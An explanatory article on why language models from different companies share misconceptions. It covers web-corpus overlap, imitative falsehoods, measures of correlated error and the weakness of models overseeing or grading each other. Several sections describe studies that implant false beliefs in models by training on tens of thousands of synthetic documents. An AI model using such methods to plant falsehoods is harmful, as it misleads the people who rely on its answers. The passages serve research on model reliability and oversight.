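# Shared misconceptions in language models trained on the same web data

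## What are shared misconceptions, and why would different models have the same ones?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting what comes next. Rival companies build their models separately, yet the models often give the same wrong answer to the same question. This is a shared error, and it is also a shared misconception when the answer reflects a false belief about the world. "Belief" here means only that a model gives the claim as true when someone asks about it. The usual explanation for shared misconceptions is that developers all train their models on the same public web pages.

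One harmless misconception is that there is a seahorse emoji. There has never been one. When people asked ChatGPT for it in 2025, the chatbot alternated between yes and no and printed various other emojis, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*. In an exchange that Futurism published, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 apologised for the confusion and then repeated that the emoji was definitely in the standard set. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly. Many people also remember a seahorse emoji, and duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, who suggests two reasons why models might make the same mistake. They may have picked up the false memory from people who wrote about it online, or they may have guessed, as a person might, that a set with so many sea animals would include a seahorse. For many other shared mistakes, it is also unclear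 whether models copied the error or arrived at it separately.

### How models learn from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of documents. Developers gather much of this text from the public internet, and text collected this way is called a web corpus. It is far too big for anyone to check every claim in it.

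After pretraining, a model will continue any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on instructions, people's preferences between answers, and graded tasks.

Training rewards a language model for matching its text, whether or not the text is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which introduced a test of popular misconceptions, coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, which is a common but false belief. GPT-3 also answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. Lin and colleagues do not count this second error as imitative, because the model had failed to learn multiplication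 from its examples. A model that learns its text more thoroughly should get more sums right, but that alone will not stop it from repeating the arthritis claim, and might make it more likely to do so.

A hallucination is a fluent statement that a model invents without support in its training text or context, such as a citation to a book that nobody wrote. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that hallucinations can arise in pretraining, in post-training or while the model is in use. The claim that a seahorse emoji exists could be an imitative falsehood that models learned from people's posts or a hallucination that they extrapolated from the other sea animal emojis, and a model's answer alone does not show which it is.

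### How much of the text is the same

The best-known shared source is Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report, reviewed 47 text-generating models that appeared between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them, or 64%, used some version of Common Crawl in pretraining. The true number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little to tell. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens. These figures cover an older generation of models, but they show how training on Common Crawl became common practice.

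The archive is an uneven sample of the web. Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a score based on how many links separate a site from every other site. A site one link away adds one to the score, a site two links away adds a half, and so on. Sites with higher scores are included more reliably and with more pages. Every crawl includes part of Wikipedia, but never all of it. About half of the addresses in each crawl also appeared in earlier ones, so two developers who start from different months will still share much of their data, especially from the most widely linked sites. The crawler runs from the United States, which biases the archive towards English. Some large sites, including the *New York Times* and Facebook, block the crawler.

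Developers do not train on the raw archive. They filter it, typically in four ways:

- they keep only certain languages, often only English
- they drop pages or lines that contain listed words or break simple rules, for instance a line with no punctuation at the end
- they use a classifier, a small AI model that keeps pages resembling a reference collection
- they remove duplicates

Most developers in Baack's sample skipped even this work and used a version that someone else had filtered. One popular choice was C4, from Google's parent company Alphabet. Another was Pile-CC, for which the nonprofit lab EleutherAI discarded non-English pages and then kept those that resembled pages Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. A filter like that selects pages by how they read and can't check whether they are accurate, so a well-written myth should pass easily.

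Convention is another reason models share training data. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version of Common Crawl in its training data partly because leaving it out would have made comparisons with earlier models unreliable.

The overlap in current models' training data is harder to establish because developers publish so little about it. In 2025 Anthropic described the data for its Claude 4 models as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text and other material, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions from OpenAI for GPT-5 and from Google for Gemini 3. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The official template calls for a list of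 all large public datasets, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both list text from Common Crawl. Each company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in total, but neither reveals which crawls it used or what share of the training text they made up. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no dataset but mentions public websites in education, government, law and research.

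The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the websites it crawls. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to cover 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that seem to need one but don't have one.

So an outsider can be confident that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 learned from some of the same pages, but can't work out how many. Common Crawl is only one source of training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run their own crawlers, which can visit the same public sites. They add private data too, which should make the models less alike. Text written by AI could make them more or less alike. OpenAI used its own earlier models and some third-party models to produce some of the training material for GPT-6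 Astra, so errors could pass from one model to another without going through the web.

### Five ways a common corpus can mislead

A web corpus can cause errors in the models trained on it because it contains falsehoods, omits relevant facts, is out of date, is skewed towards one group's assumptions, or contains technical artefacts.

The claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis is a stated falsehood that models learned from people who repeat it. Misconceptions also differ in whether the corpus contains the truth. A belief is minority-correct if the truth is present but the error appears more often, and universally wrong if the corpus contains the error and no usable statement of the truth. The knuckle-cracking belief is at worst minority-correct, since Lin and colleagues supplied a source for the right answer to each of their questions.

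Gaps in the training data can also cause misconceptions, because a model that has seen nothing on a subject may still answer. This happens most in the long tail, the many people, places, works and facts that each appear in only a few documents. Many of these invented answers differ from model to model, but some are shared. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, more than one model produced 55% of the made-up modules, which are named units of code. The paper's likely explanation is that incomplete pretraining data led the models to make similar confusions. Such gaps are hard to prove, though. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from a Chinese and an American company, invented 344 of the same names for software packages, and the study could not distinguish the effect of shared training data from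 that of similar naming habits.

Text also goes out of date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a stated knowledge cut-off of January 2025. Without a web search, the model at release would still name an official who had left office that spring. A later cut-off shortens the delay but does not remove the old pages. Developers often combine crawls from several years, so the corpus can contain both advice that was sound when written and the advice that replaced it.

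A skewed corpus can affect a model's defaults, the answers or assumptions it supplies when a question leaves them open, even if the corpus contains no false sentences. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put the same questions about 300 writing systems to four models from competing companies, and found that all four attributed some of the same features too often and others too rarely. The paper argues that the models differ in essentially everything except their reliance on the same web, but that goes too far. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, and lists similar post-training and architecture as possible causes alongside the data. Filtering can also add a skew. Baack notes that the list of banned words used to filter C4 also tends to remove harmless writing by LGBTQ communities.

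The clearest example is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which has a more complete history than most shared errors. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. Software used to digitise them had merged two columns of text, joining "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which come from two different companies. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, Snoswell and colleagues concluded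 that the phrase most likely reached them through Common Crawl. This is an inference, because the companies keep the full contents of their training data secret.

The five kinds can overlap. The phrase began as a scanning error, but by April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers, so a model trained on those papers learns it as something scientists have written.

### The agent and the advisor

Shared errors matter most when one AI relies on another. Suppose an agent, an AI that carries out tasks, can consult an advisor, a second AI that answers its questions or checks its work. The agent gains only when the advisor knows better and the agent recognises this. Say each gets 10 questions in 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one question, so the advisor could correct as many as nine of the agent's ten errors. If they get the same ten wrong, the advisor can't correct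 any of them, even though it is just as accurate overall, and its agreement may make the agent more confident in its wrong answers.

Researchers measure this overlap in several ways. The co-failure rate is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, and the false agreement rate is the share of false claims that two models both accept as true. Neither rate corrects for chance, and two weak models will miss some of the same questions by chance alone. Error correlation corrects for this by measuring how much more often two models are wrong on the same questions than would be expected by chance, given their error rates.

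Retrieval means fetching documents, often by live web search, and giving them to a model before it answers. The search can find a page that neither model was trained on, but it can also return the page they both learned the misconception from.

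## How does a false claim on the web become something a model believes?

A model predicts the next token by giving a probability to every token that could follow. Pretraining adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many passages, the probability of each continuation ends up close to how often it followed similar text.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 passages in a corpus discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and 70 assert the myth while 30 refute it. For simplicity, treat the answer as a single word, "yes" or "no", and let p be the model's probability for "yes". The usual penalty for each passage is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that appeared. The average penalty is then −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that assigned the myth a probability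 of only 0.01 would be right about arthritis nearly always, but its average penalty would be 3.23, so training would raise p towards 0.7.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software chooses from these probabilities. If it picks at random in proportion to them, 70% of answers repeat the myth, but if it always takes the most likely word, all of them do. In that second case, two companies' models can share the error even if their data differ a good deal, because one company's filters might leave 60 myth-asserting passages in every 100 and the other's 80, and both models would still give the same wrong answer every time. Learning the proportions more exactly does not correct the error either, which fits the finding that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA in 2021.

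The wording of the question matters because the model draws most heavily on text that resembles it. Suppose the 100 passages divide like this:

| Where the passage appears | Asserts the myth | Refutes it | Share asserting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums and social media | 55 | 5 | 92% |
| Medical pages | 15 | 25 | 38% |
| All passages | 70 | 30 | 70% |

A chatty question about whether cracking your knuckles is bad for you resembles the forum posts, so the probability that the model repeats the myth rises towards 92%. If the user asks whether habitual knuckle-cracking is associated with osteoarthritis of the hand, the probability falls towards 38%, and the model's most likely answer is correct. A question that assumes the myth, such as why knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, should raise the probability again, since people who ask it usually believe the myth.

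Real answers are longer than one word, which can favour a myth that is usually worded the same way. If 40 passages state the myth in identical words and 60 refute it in ten different ways, the myth can still be the most likely single continuation.

### Guessing what kind of author is speaking

In the classic view, a language model tends to produce the most frequent statement. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models also infer what kind of author is speaking. Authors who are usually right tend to share other traits, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to represent them as a group, which the paper calls a truthful persona, and then write as a member of that group would, even on a new topic. The forum and medical rows in the table are a crude version of this idea.

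To test this, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and recorded its internal activity before it began to answer. A simple classifier trained on those recordings predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Because Alpaca had seen only the question at that point, the researchers think the classifier was picking up the question's style or its false assumptions.

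"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" also describes an experiment with small models trained from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each arithmetic operator had a true and a false meaning, and each author tended to use one or the other. When some authors were truthful about nearly everything, the model could infer from an author's use of some operators that the author would be truthful about others. It could not do so dependably when each author was truthful about a different set of operators. So what a model learns depends on how true and false claims are distributed among authors, as well as on how often each claim appears. A myth that otherwise reliable sources repeat should be harder for a model to avoid than one that only unreliable sources repeat, because the model would learn it as something truthful authors say.

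In February 2026 Anthropic described a version of this idea, the "persona selection model", in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is a complete explanation or that it will still apply as post-training gets longer and more intensive.

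### Changing the share of false statements

Researchers can train a finished model further on text in which they control how often a claim appears, although nobody can rerun a commercial model's pretraining with one myth removed.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models on text stating either well-established facts or plausible false versions of them, for instance that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The researchers wrote each version in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries, and used a set of 52 items for training. The false version made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training text.

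When the false version made up 10% of the mixture in the training text, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and above every model gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64%. Typically a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Excluding those, the false share of answers was roughly a tenth at the 10% level and between a third and a half at the 50% level, not far from the mixture in the training text.

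For individual facts, however, a model would prefer the true version for a long stretch of training and then switch within a short one. When every statement was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. When asked to justify their new answers, models early in training gave coherent but false explanations, such as that helium has four protons (it has two). Later in training, the explanations broke down into repetition.

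That breakdown is one reason to be careful with these results. The extra training text covered only the 52 items, whereas in ordinary pretraining a false claim is a tiny part of a huge, varied corpus. The extra text also badly damaged the models' commonsense reasoning, and the models were small by current standards.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on ordinary web pages mixed with documents supporting false claims. For each claim, another AI wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model usually began to accept such claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

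The model also used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and mostly kept to its implanted claims through a four-turn debate with a second AI that pointed out contradictions. Training on paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as training on varied documents when the question was direct, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere.

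Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Neither notice had much effect, except on blatant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. When asked, the model could easily identify the documents as false, but it did not use this ability during training.

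One change did block the belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model gave true answers again. The researchers' explanation is that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers, which fits the persona idea. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents.

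This suggests that labeling a web page "satire" or "retracted" may not stop a model from learning the claims on it. It does not mean that debunking spreads myths, because a debunking article argues against the claim, while these documents asserted it throughout, apart from the notice.

The two experiments differ on which facts are most vulnerable. *Layer of Truth* found that models' beliefs about common, concrete facts shifted more than their beliefs about specialised ones. Slocum and colleagues found that claims were harder to implant when the model had initially rated them less likely. *Layer of Truth* used much smaller models and only false versions chosen to be plausible, and either difference could explain the differing results. Slocum and colleagues' finding suggests that the shared errors to worry about most are plausible claims on subjects where the corpus has little to contradict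 them.

### Do models favour common claims or reliable sources?

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, looked at how common a statement seems to a model. They took false claims about climate change that three 2024 models (a small version of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2) had correctly labelled false, and reworded them to sound less certain. The models stopped calling about 25% of the reworded statements false. With phrases such as "it is believed that", the figure was about 50%.

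The models also estimated, on a scale of 1 to 100, how often people make each statement. With each extra point, the odds that the model no longer labelled the statement false rose by 2.5% for Llama 3, 4.9% for DeepSeek-V2 and 7.1% for the GPT-4o version, so a ten-point difference would roughly double the odds for the GPT-4o version. But the estimates explained little of the variation in two of the three models, and they may not match how often the claims occur in the corpus. Not every changed label was a mistake, either, since "it is believed that the climate is not changing" is arguably true because some people do believe it.

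A model could resist common falsehoods if it learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, but the evidence that this happens in training is mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models can learn to give more weight to documents that look trustworthy. Slocum and colleagues tested this by attributing the false claim in their documents to well-known institutions, to believable invented ones or to no named source. The choice of source made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the model's belief on some tests, but this also changed the documents in other ways.

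Most of the 2026 work studies sources given to a model in its prompt, after training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) conflicting information. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse that preference. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma model and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions along with advice from a predictor. Both shifted towards the advised answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which should have made them rule that answer out.

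Models can do better when they have a track record to use. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes work by Zhou and colleagues showing that models can adjust their trust in other models using a history of past interactions. A web page rarely comes with such a history. Current models clearly hold some information about which sources are credible, but there is no good evidence yet that this information protects them from a myth that appears often enough in pretraining.

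### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

The experiments used falsehoods that researchers planted, but the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which began with a badly scanned page, reached the models by accident.

Retraction Watch (2025) reported how the phrase was discovered. In November 2022 a Russian chemist using the name "Paralabrax clathratus" flagged it in a paper on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for scientific fraud, searched for more examples and found that most had authors from Iran. He also found a likely source for the scanning error, a 1959 article in which "vegetative", from a sentence about cell walls, is directly across from "electron microscopy" in the next column.

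Magazinov suspected that an AI model had learned the phrase from the scan and put it into papers, which may explain some of the later ones but probably not the first. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The translation error is a better explanation for those papers. A reader of Retraction Watch gave the two confused Farsi words as *robeshi* (scanning) and *royashi* (vegetative). A commenter on Language Hat's *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* noticed that many of the papers print the phrase next to "SEM", the standard abbreviation for scanning electron microscopy. This fits a mistranslation, though a blog comment is weak evidence.

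So the web preserved two independent errors. When Snoswell and colleagues ran their completion test, a version of GPT-3.5 gave the nonsense phrase 2.2 times the probability of the next most likely alternative. "Scanning electron microscopy" must be far more common in any web corpus, but the test used snippets of the 1950s papers. Hardly any other text resembles those snippets, so one bad scan can outweigh every correct use elsewhere.

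The trace to Common Crawl has limits. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that it was possible only because OpenAI had named the dataset in its GPT-3 paper. There was no comparable disclosure for Claude 3.5. GPT-3 is also about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, which did not produce the phrase, so GPT-3 may have memorised rare text that a smaller model would have lost, even if both were trained on the same data. A model's completion of a snippet doesn't show whether it learned the phrase from the scan or from the later papers, or whether it would recommend the technique to a chemist. The method also works only for errors that someone has already spotted.

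People have helped keep the phrase in circulation. The publisher Elsevier at first defended it as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and only later issued a correction. Snoswell and colleagues note that if developers filtered out every page containing the phrase, they would also lose the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

### What post-training can and cannot undo

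Post-training can change which part of the mixture a model draws on. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which dealt with unrelated facts. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on a quarter as much data worked about as well, while training on ordinary trivia questions produced no similar gain. The model apparently already had many of the right answers, and a small amount of training made it more likely to give them. This would be like moving every question in the worked example from the forum row to the medical row.

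The gain may be partly specific to the test. On a separate set of misconceptions, human graders found that truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. "No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model can learn that without learning anything about truth. Post-training can also make a model less truthful. After training on false answers, the same model was truthful only 10% of the time.

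When developers know about a particular myth, they can train against it directly. The method that Slocum and colleagues used to implant falsehoods should work at least as well for true statements, and generating 40,000 documents cost them about $80 per claim. The model may then bring up the subject where it does not belong, though mixing in ordinary web text reduces this. Quicker methods gave poorer results. Editing the model's internal connections for one fact often changed a single statement but not what follows from it. Instructions in the prompt changed the model's answers, but it tended to abandon them under questioning.

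None of this helps with a myth that nobody at the company has noticed. Steering a model towards its more reliable sources works when only a minority of sources are right, provided the reliable ones are among them. If every source is wrong, even the most careful persona in the corpus repeats the error.

Longer reasoning barely reduced belief in false claims in Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model and the only one Slocum and colleagues tested this way. They implanted the claims in the model and told it to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one attempt, it recalled that cakes are commonly baked at 350°F, compared that with the implanted claim of 450°F, and settled on 450°F.

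## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Accurate models agree mostly because they are both right, so the rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of whether they share mistakes. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions. If each is right only half the time, both will be right on 25%. The accurate pair agrees much more often, although neither pair shares more mistakes than chance would produce. Researchers therefore use measures that exclude correct answers or adjust for them.

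### Three measures of shared error

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. The chance rate depends on the number of options. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. With ten options, they would match one time in nine. This measure doesn't account for how often both models are wrong.

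CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, covers all the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined it as the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random in proportion to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each put an average probability of 0.8 on the correct answer to four-option questions. By chance, they would agree on the correct answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.013, for a total of 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.75,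 CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 would mean the models agree no more than they would by chance, and the maximum is 1.

The false agreement rate (FA), the share of false claims that both models accept, is the closest of the three to the situation of an agent and its advisor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate it from the two models' error rates on false claims, p1 and p2, and their error correlation, r:

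FA = p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. FA cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates, because two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes.

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. Then p1p2 is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so FA = 0.01 + 0.09r. The advisor exposes any error by the agent that it disagrees with, so the share of the agent's errors it exposes is 1 − FA/0.1.

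| Error correlation | False claims that both models accept | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Even a fairly low correlation more than triples the number of false claims that neither model catches. An advisor can still be useful at these levels of correlation, since it would disagree with more than half of the agent's errors, but the agent would then have to work out which of the two was right.

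### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models' wrong answers match. They used the published answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The models mostly date from 2024 or earlier, and each leaderboard had more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

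When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where chance would produce about 13%, and 60% of the time on Helm, where chance would produce 33%. The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options and the Helm questions had four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than chance. Pairs did so more often when the models came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were both accurate.

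Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. The match probably reflects something particular to those models, since other pairs trained on similar web data shared wrong answers far less often.

Models can easily agree more often than chance predicts, though. The chance baseline assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks a wrong option at random, but test writers choose wrong options that look right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that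 more accurate models may prefer those.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a given question were to match. A wrong option that attracts nearly every model also raises this baseline, so it no longer makes a particular pair look unusually similar. They also measured how similarly the models wrote by testing how well their responses to unrelated prompts compressed together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more alike shared more wrong answers relative to the baseline. The average correlation was modest, about 0.22, but it suggests that tempting options don't fully explain why models make the same mistakes.

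For an agent that needs an advisor, the reason the errors overlap doesn't matter, because the advisor won't catch a mistake it would also make. A popular misconception is a tempting wrong answer, so a baseline that discounts tempting answers may also discount some shared misconceptions. The more serious limitation is that the rates of 42% and 60% may not apply in ordinary use, where the model isn't given a short list of answers and there are far more ways to be wrong.

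Models can also give the same wrong answer because of habits unrelated to the subject. If two models tend to answer "A" when unsure, they will share many wrong answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options so that the correct answer appeared once under each letter. With the options in their original order, one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time.

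Ali looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than their overall skill would explain. Such groups might reveal knowledge that several models lacked. The strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer instead of the content of the question, and it depended largely on Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four orders of the answer options, the remaining pattern was barely detectable. It came mainly from two pairs of nearly identical models, and possibly from Llama-3.2-1B.

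This does not overturn Kim and colleagues' result, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option a model chose. Other studies have examined the wrong options. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed answers from 189 models on 14 benchmarks, adjusting separately for preferred positions. They predicted unseen answers better when they modelled which wrong options a model chose than when they used only whether its answers were right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than their letter habits would produce, although among the three Claude models compared, this held only for the two smaller ones. Letter preferences can seriously distort results for a weak model, but they do not seem to account for most of the overlap.

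### When one model grades another

When developers have no answer key, they often use one model, called a judge, to grade another model's answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by counting an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

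An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100 and a weaker model is right on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15. The judge will mark 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers correct, four more than it got right. Now take a stronger model that is right on 90 questions. Both are right on 78 and both are wrong on eight, and they give the same wrong answer on five of those eight. The judge will mark 78 + 5 = 83 correct, seven too few, because it accepts those five wrong answers but rejects 12 correct ones on questions that it got wrong itself.

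Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges used their own knowledge to grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Across the judges, the correlation between a model's grade and its CAPA with the judge averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. They did not change a model's similarity to the judge while keeping its ability the same, so the study does not prove that similarity caused the higher grades.

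### Do better models share more of their mistakes?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to be explained by better models having only the hardest questions left to get wrong.

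Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on 91–93% of 400 response pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as unrelated judges would. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. With a correlation of 0.56, the advisor in the worked example would expose only 40% of the agent's errors.

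Leading models and small ones shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two groups. If a leading model with an error rate of 8% used a small model with an error rate of 34% as an advisor, the small model would disagree with about 55% of the leading model's errors. But about seven in eight of their disagreements would be the small model's own mistakes, so a leading model that always deferred to the small one would become much less accurate.

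These results depend more on the answer key as models become more accurate. Suppose two models each make unrelated errors on 5% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on 50 of them. On about 45 of those 50, both models will answer correctly and be marked wrong. They will appear to share about 48 errors, compared with nine expected by chance, and their error correlation will be 0.45 even though their real errors are unrelated. Ding describes one suspected key error, in which every model chose option D and the key listed B.

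Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random. The average correlation among their open-weight judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of the questions, so having a few more correct answers marked wrong made little difference. The test is less reassuring about models that are right 92% of the time.

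A second dataset, on safety preferences, provides better evidence. The same three leading models matched its labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A few bad labels could not produce that much overlap. However, the models might disagree with the labels because they share a different but reasonable view of what makes a response safe. More capable models probably do share more errors, but how many more is uncertain for the newest models.

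### Pairing models from different families

A common precaution is to choose an advisor from a different company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answers on five datasets of true and false claims. They also took a second verdict from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity.

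The worked example uses correlations from one type of probe: 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. At equal accuracy, switching from within-family to cross-family pairs would raise the share of errors exposed from 58% to 67%. In the data, false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the same switch lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

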